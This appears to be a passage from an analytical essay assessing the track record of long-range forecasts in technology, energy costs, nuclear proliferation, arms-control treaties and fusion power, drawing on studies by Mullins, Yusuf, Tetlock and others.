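Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored about 300 dated forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a ten-year forecast, that means up to three years early or late, or a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. About 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though they were allowed a wider margin in years.

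Fye and colleagues also found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. This counts against the idea that technical forecasters are generally too optimistic, because optimistic forecasters would mostly predict events too early. The result suggests that the forecasters were bad at timing but not biased in either direction.

However, that comparison leaves out the events that never happened. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), the study that Muehlhauser commissioned, shows how much difference those events can make. Mullins's team collected forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects including technology, population, energy and the economy. They were able to check 435 forecasts, set aside 12 extreme misses and applied the same 30% rule to the remaining 423.

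Early and late errors again balanced, but Mullins calculated timing errors only from the 236 of 423 predicted events that had happened. Leaving out 12 extreme misses also made the forecasters look better, because those events had come more than 23 years late. On average, the 236 events came about a year earlier than forecast. Including the 12 would make the average slightly late, even before counting the 187 events with no date.

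The table shows the results for the five methods with more than ten forecasts each. A minus sign in the last column means that events came earlier than forecast.

| How the forecasters worked | Forecasts scored | Succeeded | Events that had happened | Average timing error of those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% | 52 | +0.6 years |
| Extending a trend described in words | 36 | 42% | 25 | −0.4 years |
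| Mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 63 | −1.4 years |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 64 | −0.8 years |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 19 | −6.3 years |

The last column makes the experts look pessimistic because it covers only the predictions that came true, and those events came more than six years early. The other 39 of their 58 predictions had not come true at all. If those count as optimistic errors, the experts were too optimistic about two thirds of the time. Some events may also appear early because the forecasts were vaguely worded. One forecast from 1964 said that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although they had been using the bazooka since 1942. Mullins's team suspected that it had misunderstood such forecasts.

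Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 survey by the research organisation RAND, and choosing different documents can change the result. In Fye and colleagues' sample, expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, even if the dates were wrong. In Mullins's sample, they were the least likely of the five methods to do so. The two studies also disagree about long-range forecasts. Mullins did not find the fall to 14%, and reported success rates of 34% at ten years, 34% at 11–20 years and 37% beyond that. Among documents with at least ten forecasts in Mullins's study, success rates ranged from 18% for the RAND survey to 68% for a NASA report on space.

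Combining such different documents could hide optimism in another way. If promoters of new machines set their dates too early and officials who extend existing trends set theirs too late, the errors would cancel in the total, even if the promoters were strongly biased. Neither study separates engineers forecasting their own projects from other forecasters.

Mullins compared forecasts by subject. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, about as often as forecasts of population (41%) or natural resources (40%). Economic forecasts did worst, at 18%. That result is little evidence about treaties, because an economy depends on what many people do but doesn't require them to agree. The comparison does suggest that long-range forecasts of technology are no less reliable than forecasts in general.

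Mullins reports that every method did better than a random guess, which would succeed about 21% of the time. The statistical test does not support this, because it could show only that a method was worse than guessing, not that it was better. The experts' success rate of 17% was slightly below the random rate, though chance could explain the difference. In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser also found the random baselines in both studies unconvincing. Choosing what to forecast is part of the skill, and it is hard to say what a random forecaster would have chosen.

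Newer work still has these problems. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) found that researchers trying to predict which areas of science would grow nearly always tested their methods on past data, and seldom published a list in advance and had someone score it later. In 2020, one team named ten research areas it expected to grow exceptionally fast and promised to score the list once data for 2021 were available. *Sealed bets* found no sign that the team had done so.

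Tests on past data can still show where overconfidence comes from. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) used statistical models to estimate the chance that the best performance in a given technology would improve in a given year. Each model made 2,393 predictions covering 2005–2023. Adding twenty measures of the products on the market to a simple model based on past advances made the forecasts less accurate in most years. Advances that the larger model rated as highly probable happened less often than it predicted. Career interests and attachment to a project cannot explain a statistical model's errors, so forecasts can be too hopeful simply because they draw on too much weak information.

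### Experts compared with one another

The timing results seem to conflict with Tichy's finding that respondents who rated their own knowledge most highly were the most optimistic in the 1993 German and 1998 Austrian surveys. But Tichy compared the respondents only with one another, and most of the dates in the two surveys had not arrived when Tichy wrote in 2002. The less expert respondents may have been too pessimistic.

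Tichy's evidence that the top experts were too hopeful is indirect. Their optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations, where invention is mostly finished and the remaining work is to bring a product to market and persuade people to use it. This fits Tichy's view that experts underestimate the problems of that stage. Respondents from business were especially hopeful that their country would lead in making money from the new technology, which could reflect commercial interest as much as knowledge. Tichy recommends that panels mix top specialists with people who know the field less well.

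Felix Brandes (2009) compared a survey of this kind, from Britain's Technology Foresight Programme, with what happened. The programme had asked experts in the mid-1990s when various developments would occur, and Brandes found that they were too optimistic about those they expected soon. This supports Tichy's interpretation and is a reason not to assume that near-term forecasts are reliable. The longer-term forecasts could not yet be tested, because their dates were still in the future in 2009.

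### Costs that fell faster than experts expected

Energy experts have often made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 leading wind specialists how the cost of wind power would change (*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, 2016). By 2019, the cost of electricity from new onshore wind farms had fallen 28–36% from its 2014 level. The typical expert had given a fall that large less than a 10% chance. Offshore costs fell 28–49%, also far more than the experts had predicted.

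These experts were too cautious, even though they worked on wind power and both own-field optimism and asymmetric optimism imply that they should have been too hopeful. The more optimistic experts came closest. Some of the fall had causes outside engineering, such as unusually cheap loans and auctions that made developers compete on price, but adjusting for interest rates and the price of materials narrows the gap only a little. Five years is also a short test of forecasts that ran to 2050.

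The same error appears in other energy technologies. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), by Jing Meng and three colleagues, checked forecasts made up to ten years earlier against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts covered nuclear power, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of equipment for making hydrogen from water. For five of the six, the middle forecasts from both experts and formulas that extended past trends were above the real cost, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC. The formulas usually came closer. The experts' ranges were also too narrow, and contained the real cost much less often than the formulas' ranges did.

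Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, in *Are we too pessimistic?* (2025), reviewed 150 scenarios from 40 studies and again found projected costs too high. Batteries for storing electricity already cost less than most projections for 2030. The evidence on solar power is weaker. Most studies put the cost of a large solar plant in 2050 at $160–630 per kilowatt. The world average had already fallen to about $500 in 2025, below the highest of these projections, but it would have to fall by another two thirds to reach the lowest. The error is clearer for truck batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) reports that a curve fitted to a large collection of expert forecasts reaches about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price that battery packs reached in 2024.

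It is less clear that these experts underestimated engineers. Costs often follow Wright's law, under which each doubling of the total amount ever produced cuts the cost by about the same percentage. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A forecaster using it has to estimate how much costs fall with each doubling and how many doublings there will be.

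Suppose each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. After three doublings, a product's cost is 0.8³, or 51%, of its original cost. After six, it is 0.8⁶, or 26%. A forecaster who knows the 20% exactly but expects three doublings when there are six will predict a cost almost twice as high as the real one.

*The future arrived early* (pv magazine, 2025), an article by members of the team that reviewed the 150 scenarios, reports that the cost of solar power and batteries fell by a fairly stable percentage with each doubling of deployment, but forecasters expected too few doublings. How much solar power people install depends partly on subsidies, targets and buyers' willingness. Meng and colleagues also attribute the faster progress to widespread policies and to social and market forces. Part of what looks like pessimism about technology may therefore have been pessimism about governments and customers,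 which would fit the pessimistic half of asymmetric optimism. This inference is uncertain because cheaper panels also increase demand. It also doesn't fit onshore wind well. The cost of onshore wind fell 35–46% per doubling between 2014 and 2019, two to four times the long-run rate, so the experts would have been too cautious even if they had predicted the number of turbines correctly.

### One-off projects and repeatable products

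Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, report that energy forecasters in the 2010s were too pessimistic about offshore wind and too optimistic about nuclear power. A possible reason is that factories mass-produce solar panels and batteries and can improve them with each batch, whereas a reactor takes years to build and much of the work depends on the site.

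Data on cost overruns suggest the same thing. Bent Flyvbjerg has collected records of more than 16,000 large projects. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), his book with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives the average inflation-adjusted overrun from the original budget for each type of project. The table shows some of these figures alongside average cost reductions per doubling from earlier studies that Gambhir and colleagues cite.

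| Type of power | Fall in cost per doubling | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 23% | 1% |
| Onshore wind | 12% | 13% (all wind) |
| Gas | 14% | 16% (all fossil-fuel plants) |
| Hydroelectric dams | 1.4% (one study) | 75% |

Nuclear power stations went over budget by 120% on average and stores for nuclear waste by 238%. The Olympic Games, which each host city has to organise almost from scratch, went over by 157%. To explain the overruns, Flyvbjerg and Gardner argue that projects go better when builders can assemble them from many identical parts, as they can with a solar farm.

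Overruns are measured against each project's own budget. Every figure in that column is positive, so planners were too optimistic on average about all these kinds of project, though only barely about solar. The other column covers forecasts of costs across a whole industry years later, and experts were often too pessimistic about those. The same engineer could make both mistakes by expecting the current project to go smoothly and failing to foresee how cheap the thousandth one will be. Some overruns also come from deliberately low budgets rather than optimism.

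Computing shows the same contrast. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts did best in this field, yet information technology projects in Flyvbjerg's data overran by 73% on average. That is far above the roughly 30% that Jørgensen and Faugli give for software, partly because a minority of projects with enormous overruns pulls the average up. Manufacturers have made computer chips in vast numbers for decades, and chips have improved regularly enough to forecast, whereas a new computer system for a tax office or a hospital is a one-off.

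Other studies support the link between repetition and progress. Gambhir and colleagues cite work showing that technologies made in small units, or with simpler designs, tend to become cheaper faster. There is some evidence that experts can use this to make better forecasts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex each component was and how much it had to vary between customers or sites, then estimated the rate of cost reduction from the answers. This avoided asking experts to predict future costs, which they do badly. When Sievert and colleagues checked the method against the history of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs.

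Repetition does not explain everything. France built dozens of similar reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, but the cost per kilowatt still rose. Offshore wind turbines are enormous and stand in difficult places, yet their costs fell faster than experts expected. Developers also tend to standardise a technology once it works, so some of the apparent benefit of repetition may come from the technology being past its hardest stage. A forecaster should still trust a promised cost or date much less for a first-of-a-kind plant, such as a fusion power station, than for the next generation of a product that factories already make by the million.

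## Forecasts of nuclear proliferation and the record of treaties

Those technology forecasts are little help in judging whether experts are too pessimistic about agreement and restraint. The largest body of old forecasts on that subject concerns nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. Since the 1940s, governments and scholars have tried to predict which states would build a bomb next. People who predict too many nuclear states may be underestimating the restraint of states that could build a bomb, overestimating how easily a state can build one, or both.

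### Six decades of warnings

In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) surveyed declassified American intelligence estimates and English-language work by independent experts. Most forecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread further and faster than they did, and the independent experts exaggerated more than the intelligence agencies. Their lists of suspects included every country that went on to build a bomb, but most of the countries they listed never started a weapons programme. If every country that was once a leading suspect had gone ahead, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009 instead of nine.

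The table compares four lists from Yusuf's survey with the countries that have ever built a nuclear bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six.

| Forecaster | What the forecaster thought possible | Countries listed | Ever built a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association (US), 1960 | Able to make a few bombs within five years | 12 | 3 |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | New nuclear powers within a decade | 8 | 4 |
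| Leonard Beaton, British defence writer, 1966 | New nuclear powers by 1995 | 24 | 2 |
| CIA, 1975 | Had the potential and incentives to build nuclear explosives | 10 | 2 |

McNamara's list looks the most accurate, but of the countries on it, only China and Israel had a bomb within the decade. Beaton thought there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995, when there were eight.

The novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, gave one of the most confident warnings. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960, he granted that restricting nuclear weapons carried risks but argued that the alternative was "not a risk but a certainty". He predicted that if the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to stop testing, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and added, "Within, at the most, ten years,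 some of those bombs are going off." China tested a bomb in 1964, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Asked about the test ban talks, President Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* of 21 March that he was haunted by the feeling that "by 1970, unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers" instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also described the possibility that a president in the 1970s would face 15, 20 or 25 nations with nuclear weapons.

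People often repeat the largest of these numbers without Kennedy's "may" or "unless". Yusuf reports it as 15 to 25 new nuclear states, although Kennedy was giving a total. The total in 1970 was six, counting Israel, which has never announced its weapons, and India's test in 1974 made it seven. Kennedy's figures were far too high, but he had offered them as what might happen if the talks failed. Five months after he spoke, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban.

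### Why forecasters expected too many nuclear states

Yusuf blames much of the early error on forecasters who considered whether a country could build a bomb but not whether it wanted one. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to. Canada was already a counterexample. In 1962 Beaton and the science writer John Maddox judged that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and described Canadians as hostile to having one.

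Of the four lists, the National Planning Association's is the closest to a forecast by technical experts. One of its three authors, Christopher Hohenemser, was a physicist, and the list ranked countries by measures of technical and industrial capability. It may well have been right about which countries could make a bomb, and fails only as a prediction that they would. In his advice to Kennedy, McNamara did consider motives. He rated China's desire for the bomb as high and Israel's as moderate to high, and those were the two countries on his list that had a bomb within ten years. But he rated Egypt's desire the same as Israel's, and India's and South Africa's as low or unclear.

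Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the word "proliferation" misled people. In 1961 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter borrowed it from biology, where it describes cells that multiply by themselves, and it suggests that nuclear weapons spread automatically. In Pelopidas's view, experts who think this way remember the states that surprised them by building a bomb and forget those that surprised them by giving up.

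It is hard to test whether the "proliferation" metaphor caused the forecasting errors, but restraint has been much more common than the word implies. Pelopidas reports that at most 39 states have ever engaged in nuclear activities that might have led to a weapon. Twenty-eight gave up and ten succeeded. Between 1991 and 1996, the number of states with nuclear weapons on their territory fell. South Africa had dismantled its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons they had inherited back to Russia.

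About a quarter of the states that took some step towards a bomb built one, compared with about 5% of all states, so the base rate depends heavily on which group the forecaster uses. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known either figure, because most of the decisions had not yet been made. But few forecasters used any explicit method. Yusuf found that only the National Planning Association's studies stated the basis for their projections.

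The forecasters' technical judgements were wrong in both directions. In 1948 American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, and it repeated that estimate in August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested one. In 1957 it expected China to need more than ten years, but China took seven. It also expected China to use plutonium, but China used enriched uranium. A 1966 estimate put India's first test in 1967, but the test came in 1974. It took eight years instead of one, a delay ratio of 8, but this is weak evidence about the engineering because India may have been holding back.

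American analysts also overestimated how many weapons existing nuclear powers would build. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961, but it had four. The error alone doesn't show whether Soviet leaders chose to build fewer missiles or their engineers found them harder to produce than the Americans assumed.

Most of the people in Yusuf's survey were intelligence analysts, politicians and scholars of strategy. Their record is good evidence that forecasters underestimated restraint, but it doesn't show that engineers did so more than other people.

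### A scored comparison of specialists and generalists

Few of these forecasters gave probabilities, so it is hard to measure how pessimistic they were. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored a small set of forecasts that did include them. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group were specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

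Each year's forecasters considered 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them states. They estimated the chance that each would officially declare it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test. After 25 years, the answer was yes for five of the 42 questions. Those five involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was on the first.

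The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes. Nine of those changes happened within 25 years. The table shows the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, in percentage points.

| Topic and forecasters | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | +1 | −1 | +4 |
| Proliferation, others | +3 | 0 | +6 |
| Border changes, specialists | −4 | −2 | −4 |
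| Border changes, others | −3 | −1 | −3 |

A positive number for proliferation means the forecasters were too pessimistic, because "yes" means that another state has the bomb. The generalists' six-point error at 25 years amounts to about one extra nuclear state among 21 candidates. This error is in the same direction as those Yusuf describes, but very small compared with Beaton's 32 nuclear states.

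The forecasts of border changes were too low, and most of the changes they missed involved wars or the break-up of states. Those forecasters were too optimistic, so general pessimism about world politics doesn't explain both results. The border questions are an imperfect test of views about coordination, though, because a new border can also result from an agreement, as when South Sudan became independent in 2011 after a peace deal and a referendum.

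Tetlock and colleagues had predicted that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they studied, because alarm makes their work look more important. On average, the proliferation specialists did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons, but by less than the generalists. When the specialists gave an event a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. Their average Brier score was 0.03, against 0.06 for the generalists and 0.08 for always predicting no change. Specialists on borders did no better than generalists.

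This seems to conflict with Yusuf's finding that independent experts were more alarmist than intelligence agencies. One possible reason is that Tetlock's forecasters answered anonymously, whereas an expert who publishes a book about proliferation may want to persuade a government to act. By 1988 the specialists had also seen several decades of restraint.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gave the average 25-year forecasts for each country. This table shows some of them.

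| Country | Specialists | Others | Declared and tested within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| South Korea | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The political scientist Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists assumed every threatened state would eventually want its own bomb, because no state can fully trust a protector. Specialists also considered domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of attack. The generalists' supposed assumption resembles the mistake of treating every race as a prisoner's dilemma, and their higher estimates for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are consistent with it. But the generalists also gave lower chances to the three countries that did test. People who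 know less, and so give answers closer to the middle, would produce the same pattern.

Poast argues in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that non-specialists overestimate how easy it is to develop a nuclear weapon. If so, some of the apparent pessimism about restraint is optimism about engineering. That fits the technical half of asymmetric optimism, but these people are not technical experts. The forecasting study did not ask its forecasters to judge separately how hard a bomb is to build and how much countries want one, so it can't show how much each judgment contributed.

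The sample is also too small to support strong conclusions. Recording Iran as a nuclear state would add one event to each list of 21, raising the observed rate by 4.8 percentage points. The generalists' error at 25 years would fall from about six points to one, and the specialists would look very slightly too optimistic. Tetlock and colleagues consider Iran the only case where a different outcome was moderately plausible.

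The scale was coarse as well. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told them to write zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. Zero made up 65% of all answers. Someone who put 20 countries at 4% each would expect 0.8 new nuclear states, but their recorded answers would add up to zero. Rounding can move an answer by up to five points, which is more than most of the errors in the table. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country.

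The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The specialists' average was 11% and the generalists' was 18%. Nobody used one, but that was the likelier outcome even if 18% was right. It is much easier to judge Snow's forecast a failure, because he said explosions within ten years were certain.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Snow and Kennedy were both trying to prevent what they described, so their forecasts may have been self-defeating. Poast discusses a related forecast by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who expected Europe to become unstable again after the Cold War if NATO dissolved. NATO grew instead, so the forecast was never tested.

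A major agreement followed the alarm of the early 1960s. After China's test in 1964, President Johnson set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, which warned of a chain reaction of new nuclear states and urged a much stronger effort to prevent it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

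Yusuf thinks Kennedy's and Johnson's interest in arms control may have come partly from intelligence reports of the late 1950s, which repeatedly suggested that agreements could slow the spread of the bomb. This is plausible, but the fact that the reports came first does not prove it. The two superpowers also had a selfish reason to limit the number of nuclear states, and might have sought a treaty even without alarming forecasts.

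Alarm about nuclear weapons can also lead governments to build more of them. In 1950 the American government report NSC-68 grossly overestimated Soviet production, predicting that the Soviet Union might have 200 nuclear weapons by mid-1954. According to Yusuf, the report was instrumental in President Truman's decision to build up American forces. Yusuf concludes that exaggerated forecasts of Soviet strength encouraged arms control but also helped to justify a larger American arsenal than deterrence required.

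A self-defeating forecast can still be too pessimistic about the chance of agreement. Suppose an adviser in 1963 thinks there is a 60% chance of at least 15 nuclear states by 1975 without a treaty, but only a 10% chance with one. The adviser also thinks there is a 20% chance of a treaty. The overall forecast is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. If governments sign a treaty and few states build a bomb, nobody can check the 60%, because it applied only if there was no treaty. But the treaty is evidence that the 20% was too low. A fair test of asymmetric optimism would score the forecast of a treaty, but Snow and Kennedy never gave a probability for one.

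Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. In 1990 the strategic analysts Joseph Pilat and Robert Pendley warned that most developing countries might choose not to unless the superpowers had made significant cuts to their arsenals. The members extended the treaty indefinitely. The warning looks like another overly pessimistic forecast, but it was not fully tested either, because the superpowers had agreed to large cuts in 1991.

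### How much credit the treaty deserves

Few states have built nuclear weapons, but this does not show that the treaty restrained the others. Many states had little interest in the bomb before the treaty existed. In 1962, Beaton and Maddox assessed ten candidate countries and described the mood in eight as non-nuclear. Six of those eight never built a bomb. Countries that did not want nuclear weapons gave up least by signing, so a simple comparison of members with non-members will make the treaty look more effective than it was.

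*Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) credits a combination of treaties, American promises to defend allies, and penalties for countries caught trying to build a bomb with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Yusuf gives particular weight to the promises of protection. Pelopidas is more doubtful about them, because Britain and France built bombs despite American protection, while South Africa and Libya gave up their programmes without any. Egypt abandoned its nuclear ambitions in the early 1970s, even though its position had worsened since the 1950s and Israel's programme had become better known.

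The treaty has also failed in important cases. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq and Libya secretly pursued weapons while they were members.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for states choosing whether to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence for the treaty than a count of nuclear states, but it depends on a statistical model of why states join. The treaty can also affect states that stay outside it, for example by making nuclear exports harder to buy, and comparing members with non-members would not measure that effect.

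The broader evidence on treaties is much less encouraging. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that showed potential to make these treaties more effective.

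The record of treaties counts against the idea that experts are generally too pessimistic about coordination. Someone who expected a typical treaty outside trade and finance to achieve little would have been right more often than wrong. Forecasters should also specify what they are predicting about an agreement, because governments may sign a treaty and then ignore it, or obey it without solving the problem. An expert could underestimate the chance that governments will sign a treaty and still be right to doubt that it will change anything.

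Hoffman and colleagues' average may not apply directly to arms control, for several reasons. A government that breaks a human rights treaty mainly harms its own people, so other governments have little reason to retaliate, but one that breaks an arms treaty may prompt its rivals to arm. The treaties studied are also not a random sample, because researchers chose them and needed data on them. If nearly every state joins a treaty and changes its behaviour, a real effect can be hard to detect because few non-members are left for comparison. Averaging across such different agreements can also hide a few large successes among many failures.

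The finding on enforcement is easier to apply to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but still debatable. Inspectors can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear powers can block a response. Much of the pressure on suspected states has come from American sanctions and threats to withdraw protection, which are not part of the treaty. These measures may have made the treaty work better than its text alone would have, and they make its effect harder to separate from that of American power.

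### Proliferation risk in the 2020s

Brewer and colleagues fear that these sources of restraint are weakening. The trends they list include growing nuclear arsenals, allies' declining trust in American protection, the rise of authoritarian leaders and countries' increasing ability to avoid sanctions. They examined South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as possible future nuclear states but did not try to predict how many states would build a bomb.

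Some of the conditions that worried them have since worsened. Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Each event could give a threatened state more reason to want a bomb, although the attacks on Iran also show the danger of trying to get one.

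A UN panel gave a similar warning in 2004, saying that the treaty system might soon erode beyond repair and lead to a "cascade of proliferation". North Korea tested a nuclear weapon two years later, but no cascade followed. According to Tetlock and colleagues, there were still nine nuclear-armed states in 2023: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

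The base rate for new nuclear states in the next decade depends on the starting year. From 1965 to 2023, five states built their first bomb: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one new nuclear state in ten years would be about 59%. Only North Korea counts from 1991 to 2023, since Pakistan could already make a bomb before its first test in 1998, and that rate gives about 26%. A forecaster who thinks American protection and sanctions have lost much of their force since 2023 would have reason to go above 26%, but even 59% is the chance of at least one new nuclear state, not of the dozens that Beaton imagined.

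## Fusion power and self-driving cars

While some experts were predicting dozens of nuclear-armed states, others expected fusion to be running power stations within a generation. It still isn't, and fusion has become the standard example of engineers promising too much. Self-driving cars became another in the 2010s. People cite both because they were late, so these cases can't show how late technology usually is. But both histories include many promises with specific dates, and enough detail about the delays to ask whether engineering or politics caused them.

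### What a fusion power station has to do

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel must first become a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose their electrons. The first goal is net energy, which means the reactions release more energy than goes into heating the fuel. Physicists call the ratio of the two Q, so net energy is a Q above 1. A power station needs a much higher Q, because its equipment uses far more electricity than reaches the fuel as heat. The station must also run almost continuously, make its own tritium, withstand years of radiation damage and sell electricity at a competitive price.

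The US National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, reached net energy on 5 December 2022. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a capsule of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules, a Q of about 1.5. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly a hundred times what the fuel released. By May 2026 the facility had achieved ignition ten times, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, a collection of expert views. It fires up to three times a day, while a laser power station would need to fire about ten times a second, nearly 300,000 times as often.

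### Seventy years of fusion dates

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy programme, made the first famous forecast of fusion power when he opened a UN conference in Geneva in August 1955. His wording, quoted in a booklet by the UN's nuclear agency (IAEA, 2008), could be read as predicting only a laboratory demonstration. But he added that this would solve the world's energy problem for ever, and Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that he forecast useful electricity by 1975. Some scientists at the conference thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted that it was conservative.

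The table lists this forecast with later ones. Delay ratios use the end of the year named, unless the forecaster gave a more exact date. "At least" marks a target that nobody is known to have reached by late 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Wording or target | Due | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha, 1955 | "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" | 1975 | Net energy in 2022, no power station | 3.4 for net energy, at least 3.6 for electricity |
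| Peter Thonemann, British fusion physicist, 1958 | Break-even "may well take ten years" | 1968 | 2022 | 6.4 |
| US programme plan, 1976, middle budget | Demonstration reactor | 1998 | Not built | At least 2.2 |
| ITER, original schedule, 2006 | First plasma | 2016 | Not reached | At least 2.0 |
| ITER, 2009 | First plasma | Late 2018 | Not reached | At least 1.8 |
| ITER, 2010 | First plasma | November 2019 | Not reached | At least 1.8 |
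| ITER, 2016 | First plasma | 2025 | Not reached | At least 1.1 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2021 | Net energy from its SPARC machine | 2025 | Still under construction in August 2026 | At least 1.2 |
| Helion, 2023 | Electricity for Microsoft | 2028 | Not yet due | None yet |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2024 | Electricity for the grid | Early 2030s | Not yet due | None yet |

ITER is an experimental reactor that the European Union and six other members, including China, Russia and the United States, are building in southern France. Its designers want a Q of at least 10, but it will not generate electricity. The 2006 schedule put first plasma, an early test of the machine, in 2016. *ITER Council Adopts New Schedule* (2009) reported that this had slipped to late 2018. ITER (2010) moved it to November 2019 and ITER (2016) to 2025. The latest schedule, from 2024, has research starting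 in 2034. Each of the five schedules put first plasma or the start of research about nine or ten years away, so by this measure the wait has not shrunk since 2006.

The comparison makes the latest schedule look slightly worse than it is. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the 2025 date was for a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, whereas a much more complete machine should start in 2034. The more important experiments, which use deuterium and tritium, slipped only from 2035 to 2039, though in 2009 ITER had expected them to begin in mid-2026.

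In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) fitted a trend to 45 published statements about how far away fusion was. They concluded that scientists had put it 19 years away in about 1993, 28 years away in about 2003, and 18 years away by 2023. The 1993 figure implies a date of about 2012. But several of the statements are versions of the joke that fusion is always 30 or 50 years away, which Takeda and colleagues counted as literal forecasts. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what anyone expected.

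ITER's managers blamed the latest delay on the pandemic, components that were harder to make than expected, faulty parts and over-optimistic planning. Director-General Pietro Barabaschi said the project would have missed its old schedule even without the pandemic and the faults, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June*. Coordination problems also caused delays. *Approved! Council gives project green light to proceed* (Griffith, 2010) reports that a meeting in June 2010 failed to settle the funding because the Europeans were still debating it. The French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in 2022 over radiation shielding, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

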